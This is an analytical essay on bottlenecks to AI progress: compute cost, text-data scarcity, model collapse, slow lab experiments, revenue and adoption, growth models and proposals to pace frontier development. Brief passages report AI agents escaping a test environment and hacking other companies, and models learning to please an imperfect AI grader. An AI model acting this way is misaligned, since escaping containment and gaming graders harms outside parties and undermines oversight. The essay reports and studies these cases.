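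The starting estimate matters less than the price of compute. If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is ten times too high, runs would reach each cost in the table only about two years later, because costs triple each year. If compute stopped getting cheaper, the 2031 run would cost $1.9 trillion instead of $320 billion, and only exceptional revenue from AI could pay for it.

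## Could a shortage of data slow progress?

A bigger training run needs more data as well as more chips and power. Human-written text on the public web could run short around the end of the decade. Developers have partly made up for this by having models practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, which works well for mathematics and programming. But models can't learn how a new drug affects people from practice inside a computer, so a lack of data could limit AI far more in medicine than on today's benchmarks.

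### The stock of human text

Developers count text in tokens, the fragments that a model reads and predicts, each about 0.8 of an English word. The best-known forecast of when developers will run out of text is *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). In the first version, they expected high-quality text to run out in 2026. By the time they revised it in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), developers had learned to get more from the same text, sometimes by training on it several times.

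The revised forecast estimates the supply in three steps:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that makes over 400 trillion tokens. (The paper's central estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.)
2. Only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough to be worth training on.
3. Repeated training on the same text can be worth as much as having three to five times as much of it.

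After these adjustments, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens and expected it to grow slowly. The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The central estimate for when training sets would match the stock was therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

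They also estimated demand from compute, using a scaling law for the amount of text that makes the best use of a training run:

tokens = √(20/6 × operations)

By this formula, 400 trillion tokens would suit a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Developers often "overtrain", which means training a smaller model on more text so that it costs less to run. With five times as many tokens per adjustable number, a training run with the same compute uses √5 ≈ 2.2 times as much text, and the shortage arrives about a year earlier.

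Training runs are still well short of that size. For GPT-6 Astra, which an outside estimate puts at 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the formula gives 56 trillion tokens, or 125 trillion with fivefold overtraining. If compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, demand for text will roughly double every year and reach 400 trillion tokens in the middle of 2029, or in spring 2028 with overtraining. Both dates are probably too early, because some of Astra's compute must have gone into reinforcement learning instead of reading text. Most of this year's Claude models, at under 10²⁶ operations, would need less than 18 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion if overtrained. The pretraining loss of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models is still falling, which would be surprising if good text had already run out.

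The supply of new human text is getting worse, though. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the number fell below 50,000, according to 爱范儿's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), and the most skilled contributors were more likely to leave. Some languages have much less text to begin with. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets by 2028. AI companies have also been buying used books in orders of up to a million, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*.

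Private messages and closed social networks hold far more text than all those books. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and doing so would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be far too expensive. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

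### How practice produces training data

Reinforcement learning can produce new training data from a model's own attempts at a problem. A common version works like this:

1. Developers collect problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming jobs with tests.
2. The model tries each problem, say, 16 times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
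3. The program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Software subtracts the average score from each individual score. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
5. The training procedure adjusts the network to make the attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be near the limit of what the model can do. The chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6 percent for a problem the model solves once in a thousand tries, and 97 percent for one it solves one time in five. As the model improves, it can start to solve harder problems, so the same collection can stay useful for some time.

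Practice uses a lot of compute for the information it yields. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token it predicts, but when it practices, it may get only a single mark of right or wrong for an attempt of 20,000 tokens. So for subjects in which a computer can mark the answers, a shortage of data mostly means that training needs more compute.

Mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check answers quickly, inexpensively and fairly reliably. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a computer can run a program to see whether it passes its tests, although a bad program may pass weak tests. Games have the same advantage, and AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Villalobos and colleagues note that AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data, which software generates.

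The same combination of guessing and checking can produce new discoveries. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) looks at the puzzle of how many points a network can have if each point has a limited number of connections and any point is within a few steps of any other. A public table lists the best known answer for each of 126 versions of the puzzle. Between January and early October 2026, people replaced records 192 times, in 80 of the 126 versions. Past record-keeping was incomplete, and DeBardeleben cautions that the burst doesn't prove AI was responsible.

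### When models learn from other models

Training on model output can also make a model worse. Suppose an older model uses a rare expression in one sentence out of 100, and a new model trains only on 100 sentences that the older one generated. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case neither the new model nor any later model trained on its output will learn it. Over several generations, unusual material disappears and the output drifts toward the average.

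Researchers call this model collapse. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in several types of model, according to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). *Model Collapse* also cites a Pew finding that over a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's launch show signs of AI authorship. Hi-News.ru's *Почему нейросети могут сломаться уже через несколько лет?* (2026) describes newer research with a similar result for models trained mostly on other models' text.

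In several of the experiments that Villalobos and colleagues reviewed, mixing human text with the generated text reduced the damage. Human text from before ChatGPT still exists, and developers can keep using it alongside generated text, so collapse is mainly a danger for those who train on unsorted text from the internet.

Automatic checking has the opposite effect on rare material. If one attempt in a hundred solves a problem, training on all the attempts without sorting them may lose the solution, but reinforcement learning rewards it and makes it more common. The checker adds information the model did not have by identifying the correct attempt.

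### Subjects without an answer key

No program can reliably grade a business plan, a history book or a choice of research question. Developers can have another model grade the work, but the first model may then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even when the grader is wrong. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered it unclear whether the success of synthetic data would extend to work that is hard to verify, and this remains unclear. The acceleration that Epoch measured is concentrated in mathematics and programming, as one would expect if gains there carry over poorly to other work, but there are few good measures of progress in other areas.

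Protein design is an encouraging case. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* describes a test in which Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. This work has historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. The result shows that models can be useful in a field where a computer can't confirm the answer. It doesn't show that practice in mathematics made the models better at biology, since they had also read a great deal of biology.

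In such fields, people do much of the checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to clarify, check or revise the output, and did so more often when the work required greater expertise.

### Experiments take time

Between 22 and 35 percent of Claude's individual protein designs worked, and it took physical tests to find out which. DeBardeleben argues that better reasoning can get more out of existing measurements but can't supply a measurement that nobody has made.

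More equipment speeds up some experiments. If a robot needs a million attempts to learn a movement, at 30 seconds each, one robot working nonstop would take almost a year, while a thousand robots would take about eight hours. However, somebody still has to buy and repair the robots. Simulated practice can also save time, but only if the simulation resembles the real world closely enough.

Other experiments can't be sped up with more equipment. To learn whether a treatment helps people survive for five years, doctors have to follow patients for five years. A larger trial gives a more precise answer, but not an earlier one. If designing a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, cutting the design stage to a day reduces the total from twelve years to about eight. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, an AI system that did weeks or months of reading and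 analysis in hours. The treatment it identified for a common cause of blindness is still only a candidate.

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The researchers came from online panels, so the sample may overrepresent enthusiastic AI users.

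A longer queue of ideas doesn't by itself mean more discoveries, and the survey did not measure how good the waiting ideas were. Suppose a laboratory produces ten ideas a month, can test only ten, and finds that one in ten is right. If AI triples the number of ideas, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, and its queue grows by 20 ideas a month. If AI helps it choose better, so that one in five tested ideas is right, it makes two discoveries a month, but even perfect choices could yield only ten. Further gains would require more valuable ideas or faster experiments. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) also reports that about half of the surveyed scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, and such projects tend to lead to smaller discoveries.

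Automated laboratories can run some experiments day and night. According to DeBardeleben, they work best with standard samples and instruments and are less useful for fieldwork or unique observations. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that these labs are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) includes a model of how much AI could eventually add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives these estimates for the growth in scientific output on a fixed budget:

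| Scenario | Computational fields | Laboratory sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI, widely adopted | about 2 times (computing, statistics) | 1.4 times (chemistry) |
| AI does all the non-physical work | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

Laboratory scientists spend about 40 percent of their time on physical work. If everything else took no time, each scientist could do 2.5 times as much (1/0.4). The model's estimate is higher, perhaps because money saved on desk work could pay for more laboratory work. These gains are calculated rather than observed, and the calculations leave out some of the cost of equipment and materials.

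### How each shortage would change the curve

Running out of human text would slow the ECI's rise, probably gradually, because models learn less from each extra pass over the same text. In the worst case, extra training compute would become useless, and progress would fall from 14 points a year to about 8 if algorithms kept improving at their current rate. The real drop would probably be smaller, since developers could use the compute to train models through practice instead.

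AI progress could plateau in some fields for lack of automatic checks, but the ECI might hardly show it. Benchmarks need a scoring rule too, so they mostly test the kinds of work that models can practise. The index could keep rising by 14 points a year while AI made little progress at judging which research questions are worth asking.

Slow physical experiments would have almost no direct effect on the ECI, because nearly all research on AI software happens on computers. A software feedback loop could accelerate even if clinical trials took as long as they do now. Research in biology and chemistry might become a few times faster and then stay at that pace until lab work became faster.

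## How does adoption change the course of progress?

Slow adoption, like slow experiments, can delay the effects of a better AI model, because a model changes little outside the company that built it until people use it. Customers also pay for much of the compute used to develop the next model, so the pace of adoption can speed up or slow down AI development itself.

### Customers pay for the next model

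Todd found that revenue at the frontier companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so overall growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. In the spring, Todd asked whether Anthropic could sustain that pace once it had caught up with OpenAI and had less market share left to win.

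So far, adoption has not changed the course of progress. Anthropic's revenue was $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahn's (2026) article on the company's IPO prospectus, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the second quarter, according to *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026). These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so quarterly growth fell from almost 150 percent to 45 percent. Revenue would still more than quadruple after four quarters of 45 percent growth.

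Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the slower quarter partly on models that customers disliked and expects growth to pick up again. Growth showed little sign of picking up by the end of October, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Had it kept growing at the third quarter's pace, it would have been closer to $92 billion.

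OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By the end of November, growth had stalled. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that annualised revenue was $50 billion, about the same as two months before and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, although GPT-6.2 Astra had just tied for the top score on the ECI. Two months is a short time, but customers apparently don't always spend more when a model does better on benchmarks.

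Much of this money goes into development. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion, or about 60 percent of its revenue, on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, compared with $2.4 billion on running its models for customers. Mowshowitz describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to build better ones, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

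### What if revenue falls short?

AI companies have to order compute years before they know how much of it customers will pay for. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is a little over $100 billion a year, more than its current revenue. Kahn explains that Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use little, while many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future sales.

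Investors can cover a shortfall for a while. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and Landymore reports that the listing raised another $81 billion. OpenAI is in a weaker position. It had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round.

If investors stopped covering the gap, spending on training would eventually have to follow revenue. The table shows how that would affect the ECI, using the same assumptions as before: the price of compute falls by 30 percent a year, and algorithms become six times as efficient. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows by the same percentage as growth in compute.

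| Revenue growth per year | Growth in training compute | ECI points a year, algorithms unaffected | ECI points a year, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.3-fold | 14 | 14 |
| 2-fold | 2.9-fold | 12 | 10 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 11 | 7 |
| None | 1.4-fold | 9 | 3 |

Revenue has to triple every year to keep the ECI rising in a straight line. If revenue stopped growing, the ECI would rise more slowly, but it would still rise as long as compute kept getting cheaper. The slowdown might also take a few years to begin, because companies have already ordered so much compute. Even if one of these companies went bankrupt, its suppliers would still have the chips and could rent them to somebody else.

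A loss of confidence across the whole industry would be worse. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). That is a larger share of the economy than the booms in railways, highways and telecommunications. The summary of his paper, Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), warns that companies increasingly pay for data centres with forms of debt that hide the risk.

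In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates current spending on data centres at about $840 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of about $131 billion, less than a sixth as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap because other companies also earn money from these data centres, but lenders are clearly counting on much more growth.

### From invention to everyday use

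The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes four stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same name.

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop more capable methods | Large language models |
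| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | An AI code editor |
| Adoption | People and companies start using the products | Individuals make simple apps with AI |
| Diffusion | Organisations, habits and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation |

The ECI measures only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, so no change in Epoch's ECI trend can refute it.

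Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics. Installing it didn't save factory owners much. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting, industry by industry.

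Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, a step doctors take when they already suspect sepsis. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, because developers couldn't safely test unreliable cars on millions of roads at once.

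Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headlines about how many people use AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. Later surveys found a similar pattern. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, and that about 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives and found adoption "already widespread but shallow".

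### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

Wells (2026) points out in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* that AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at comparable stages. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a PC was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, so counting users makes AI's adoption look faster than it is.

Anthropic's revenue is harder to dismiss in this way. About 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, so it measures how intensively they use AI. It grew 14-fold in a year, but from a small base. The combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI equals about 0.4 percent of US GDP, and some of it comes from outside the US.

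AI agents could also remove some of the obstacles that slowed electricity. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors, but an agent that could read the files, learn the software and ask colleagues for help, as a new employee does, would fit into a company as it is. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, but it depends on agents that are much more reliable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, and that many companies won't share sensitive data with AI developers. Somebody also has to take responsibility when an agent makes an expensive mistake.

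AI companies have fewer of these problems when they adopt their own models. They don't have to wait for a public release, and their staff already know how the models work. Todd describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers in the spring, in which one thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50 percent chance of qualifying after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody thought so of Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. (Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further with the researchers.)

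The feedback loop in AI research therefore needs only a few companies to adopt AI, as Anthropic has already begun to do. If hospitals and law firms take 30 years to reorganise, they will delay most of AI's benefits to the public, but they can slow the loop only by spending less on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI might speed up its own development without limit, though they think automation is more likely to increase gradually. Their argument is much stronger against a sudden transformation of the economy than against an intelligence explosion inside AI companies.

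### Nordhaus's economic singularity

For economists, a singularity is a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) modelled the conditions under which computers could cause one, and concluded that it depends mainly on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour.

The economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Failed Singularity Model* describes a typical run of the model, in which the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation never changes.

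To see why in a simplified case, suppose the number of machines is also constant and their owners initially receive 30 percent of all income. Output then grows by 10 percent times the machines' share of income. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses increasingly replace workers with better machines, so the machines' share rises. If it is below 1, better machines make labour the scarce input, so their share falls.

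| Year | Growth if the elasticity is 1.25 | Growth if the elasticity is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 0.04% |

In the full model, people also invest some of the extra output in more machines, which lets growth rise beyond 10 percent. Growth is super-exponential, but output never becomes infinite at a finite date, so there is no mathematical singularity. The acceleration is also very slow. Even with the higher elasticity, growth takes a century to rise from 3 to 7.4 percent.

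Nordhaus derived six tests from the model for whether such an acceleration had begun. For example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital's share of income should be rising towards 100 percent. By Hanson's count, the economy was moving in the wrong direction on four of the six. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post on the paper, summarises the conclusion as no singularity before 2100. All of this predates today's AI models, so the tests are now more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

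### The weakest link

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in 2017 that the economy depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another. If so, the essential tasks that are hardest to improve limit growth, however good machines become at the rest.

Suppose it takes ten hours of work to produce something, and AI takes over nine of them. Every unit still needs the remaining hour of human work, which can't be sped up. If all the workers move to that last task, they can produce at most ten times as much as before, even if AI becomes a million times better at the rest. If they can't move, for example because they lack the training, output doesn't rise at all. A tenfold increase would still transform the world, but if it took 50 years, growth would average only 4.7 percent a year.

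Fixed proportions give the lowest limit. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, the limit is 100-fold, by the formula Tadepalli applied to AI research. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Suppose AI takes over another 10 percent of the original tasks every year, with tasks again in fixed proportions.

| Year | Share of tasks people still do | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
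| 5 | 50% | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0% | no limit |

This is a hyperbola, 10/(10 − t), even though automation advanced linearly. Automating the first half of the tasks only doubles output, and nearly all the gain comes from the last few. Real output wouldn't become infinite in year 10, because AI would still need power, materials and machines. The last tasks are also likely to be the hardest to automate, or ones that people want other people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor add that automated work becomes cheap and people then move on to other tasks, some of them new, so the share left to people may never reach zero.

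### Where the economy stands

Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the data centre boom has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the stock market boom that came with it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to American output.

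These figures cover only the effect of the extra spending, not any gain from AI making workers more productive. In *What If?*, a page of similar simulations, Furman warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses and handles the financial system poorly. Using that model, he estimates that if the boom ended and the stock market gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, with no recession. A wave of defaults on data centre debt could therefore do more damage than he estimates.

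US productivity growth has risen in recent years, as Nordhaus's first test requires, but AI is probably not the main reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the rise has causes that predate generative AI and that AI's effect has been small so far. Furman sees some signs of a gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large".

Productivity gains from AI may be late. Fortune (2026) reports that executives describe larger gains than researchers can measure in their companies' revenue, and that economists at the San Francisco Fed compare the present to the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but wasn't yet visible in the data.

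Labour's share of US income has fallen over the past few decades, which is the direction Nordhaus's second test requires. But the decline began long before generative AI, and workers still receive roughly half of all income. National statistics would also be a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion, because the explosion would start in a few companies that employ a tiny fraction of the workforce.

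## Can governments and companies slow progress on purpose?

In 2026, the heads of several AI companies proposed deliberately slowing AI progress. Their most concrete idea is a compulsory wait between generations of models. If everyone obeyed it, this would rule out a mathematical singularity, but progress could still become much faster than it is today. The main US state laws on frontier developers don't limit how fast AI advances.

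### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. A week later, AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

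In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so the letter would have no direct effect on the pace of AI progress, but it could make a later slowdown possible. Having the tools ready matters if an intelligence explosion is hard to recognise until a few months before its peak, as Li and colleagues calculated.

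Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to start sooner. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though progress "will still seem fast". In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined US legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

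In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, instead proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

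### What a required wait would do to the curve

If Amodei's wait applied to every generation, it would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out a mathematical singularity by Ord's theorem. This is an inference from a mathematical model.

The wait would hold up little progress while development is slow, but much more if development became fast. The table's figures apply only if work on the next model stops until the wait is over.

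| Time to develop a generation | Pace with a 60-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 86% of normal | 80% of normal |
| 6 months | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 60% | 50% |
| 30 days | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 10% | 7% |

People and older models could keep working during the wait, so the real loss would be smaller. But the pattern is useful for a safety rule, since the wait would slow today's progress only a little but slow an intelligence explosion a lot.

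A wait between model generations would still allow very fast growth. At most about four generations fit into a year with a 90-day wait, and about six with a 60-day wait. If each generation added 10 points to a model's ECI score, the score could rise by 40 to 60 points a year, compared with 14 on Epoch's current trend line. If each generation doubled the efficiency of AI software, efficiency could grow 16- to 64-fold a year, compared with perhaps sixfold now. The wait doesn't limit the gain per generation, so even super-exponential growth would be possible.

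Companies might also avoid the wait by splitting a big improvement into small ones. If "much stronger" meant a gain of 10 points, a company could make three gains of 4 points in quick succession without waiting. To prevent this, the rule would need to apply to the total gain since the last wait.

A deliberate slowdown would also have to cover how companies use their models internally. According to Nolan, US export controls suspended two Anthropic models for weeks in 2026, and officials delayed GPT-5.6, so the government has already slowed some releases. But a company can use a model for research before releasing it, so a delayed release affects the feedback loop mainly by reducing revenue.

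### Speed limits and capability limits

Ord lists several other possible restrictions that would each change the curve differently, including a cap on how much capability may rise each month and enforced pauses at certain levels.

| Rule | Fastest growth it allows |
|---|---|
| Minimum time per generation | Super-exponential, without a singularity |
| Maximum percentage gain per month | Exponential |
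| Maximum number of points per month | A straight line |
| Maximum capability until a safety milestone | A staircase |

If a rule limited increases in the ECI score to 2 points a month, for example, the score could rise by at most 24 points a year, however strong the feedback became. Steady linear progress would then be the fastest the law allowed. The rule's effect would depend heavily on the scale it used, though, since a cap on ECI points would still allow METR's time horizon to grow exponentially.

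Altman and Brockman's plan would produce the staircase. If the limits are 10 points apart and companies take 18 months to develop the safeguards for each step, capability could rise by only about 7 points a year in the long run. Safety research would then determine how fast AI progresses. If AI made that research ten times as fast, the same rule would allow 67 points a year.

AI progress could jump when a hold ends. During an 18-month hold, companies would keep buying chips and might find better methods, so they could reach the next limit soon after getting permission. Smaller steps between limits would reduce the danger of a sudden jump, but each step would need its own safety test.

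### Perplexity as a yardstick

A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's leaders suggest perplexity, which Constantin quotes them as calling their "closest approximation of model IQ". The logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

where n is the number of tokens in the test text and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its log-perplexity is 0.80 and its perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2. Better predictions bring both numbers down. OpenAI keeps the code it uses for this test out of the training data, as Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains.

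Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree not to cross a set limit until they reach a definite safety milestone, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Companies may not have much time to agree, because OpenAI's models would cross that whole range in about seven weeks at the pace they have kept since February, compared with 11 months at their earlier pace.

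As the basis for a limit, perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute, because it also reflects better pretraining methods. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred perplexity to compute alone for this reason but was unsure that it was the right measure. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a compute limit at that level would have missed much of the recent progress.

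Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it. A Japanese news summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists three objections:

1. Perplexity doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
2. Companies can move the number by changing the training mix or the format of the test.
3. A limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

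The first objection is the most serious. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so a limit on perplexity alone would not have restricted the advance to reasoning models. The third objection follows from the first, because companies would have good reason to focus on improvements the limit doesn't cover.

Comparing companies is difficult too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 1,000 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, dividing 1,000 by those counts gives log-perplexities of 0.80 and 0.63. Only the second model would have crossed a limit of 0.68. Testers could fix this by dividing by the number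 of characters instead and giving every model the same secret text, but that wouldn't help with reinforcement learning.

Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last most directly affects whether an explosion happens, but it is also the hardest to measure. Pachocki also proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give perplexity.

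### Who would benefit from a slowdown?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. Large companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than small ones, and delaying every company equally would keep the leader in front.

Some people who favour regulation distrust the plan's author. The political communication scholar David Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower one. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. His argument supports having someone else write the rules, but it gives no reason to reject a delay.

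Amodei's plan only partly fits the charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and says that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Both positions would expose Anthropic to more regulation and legal risk. Altman and Brockman's proposal is even harder to explain as protection for the leader, because rivals could catch up while the leader waited at a limit.

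Other critics think the companies are doing too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate" and objects to the company racing towards superintelligence to set a good example.

### Competition with rivals and with China

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. They might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. When one of OpenAI's agents escaped in September, the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a company can stop for a while on its own, but it is weak evidence that one would do so with every generation of models.

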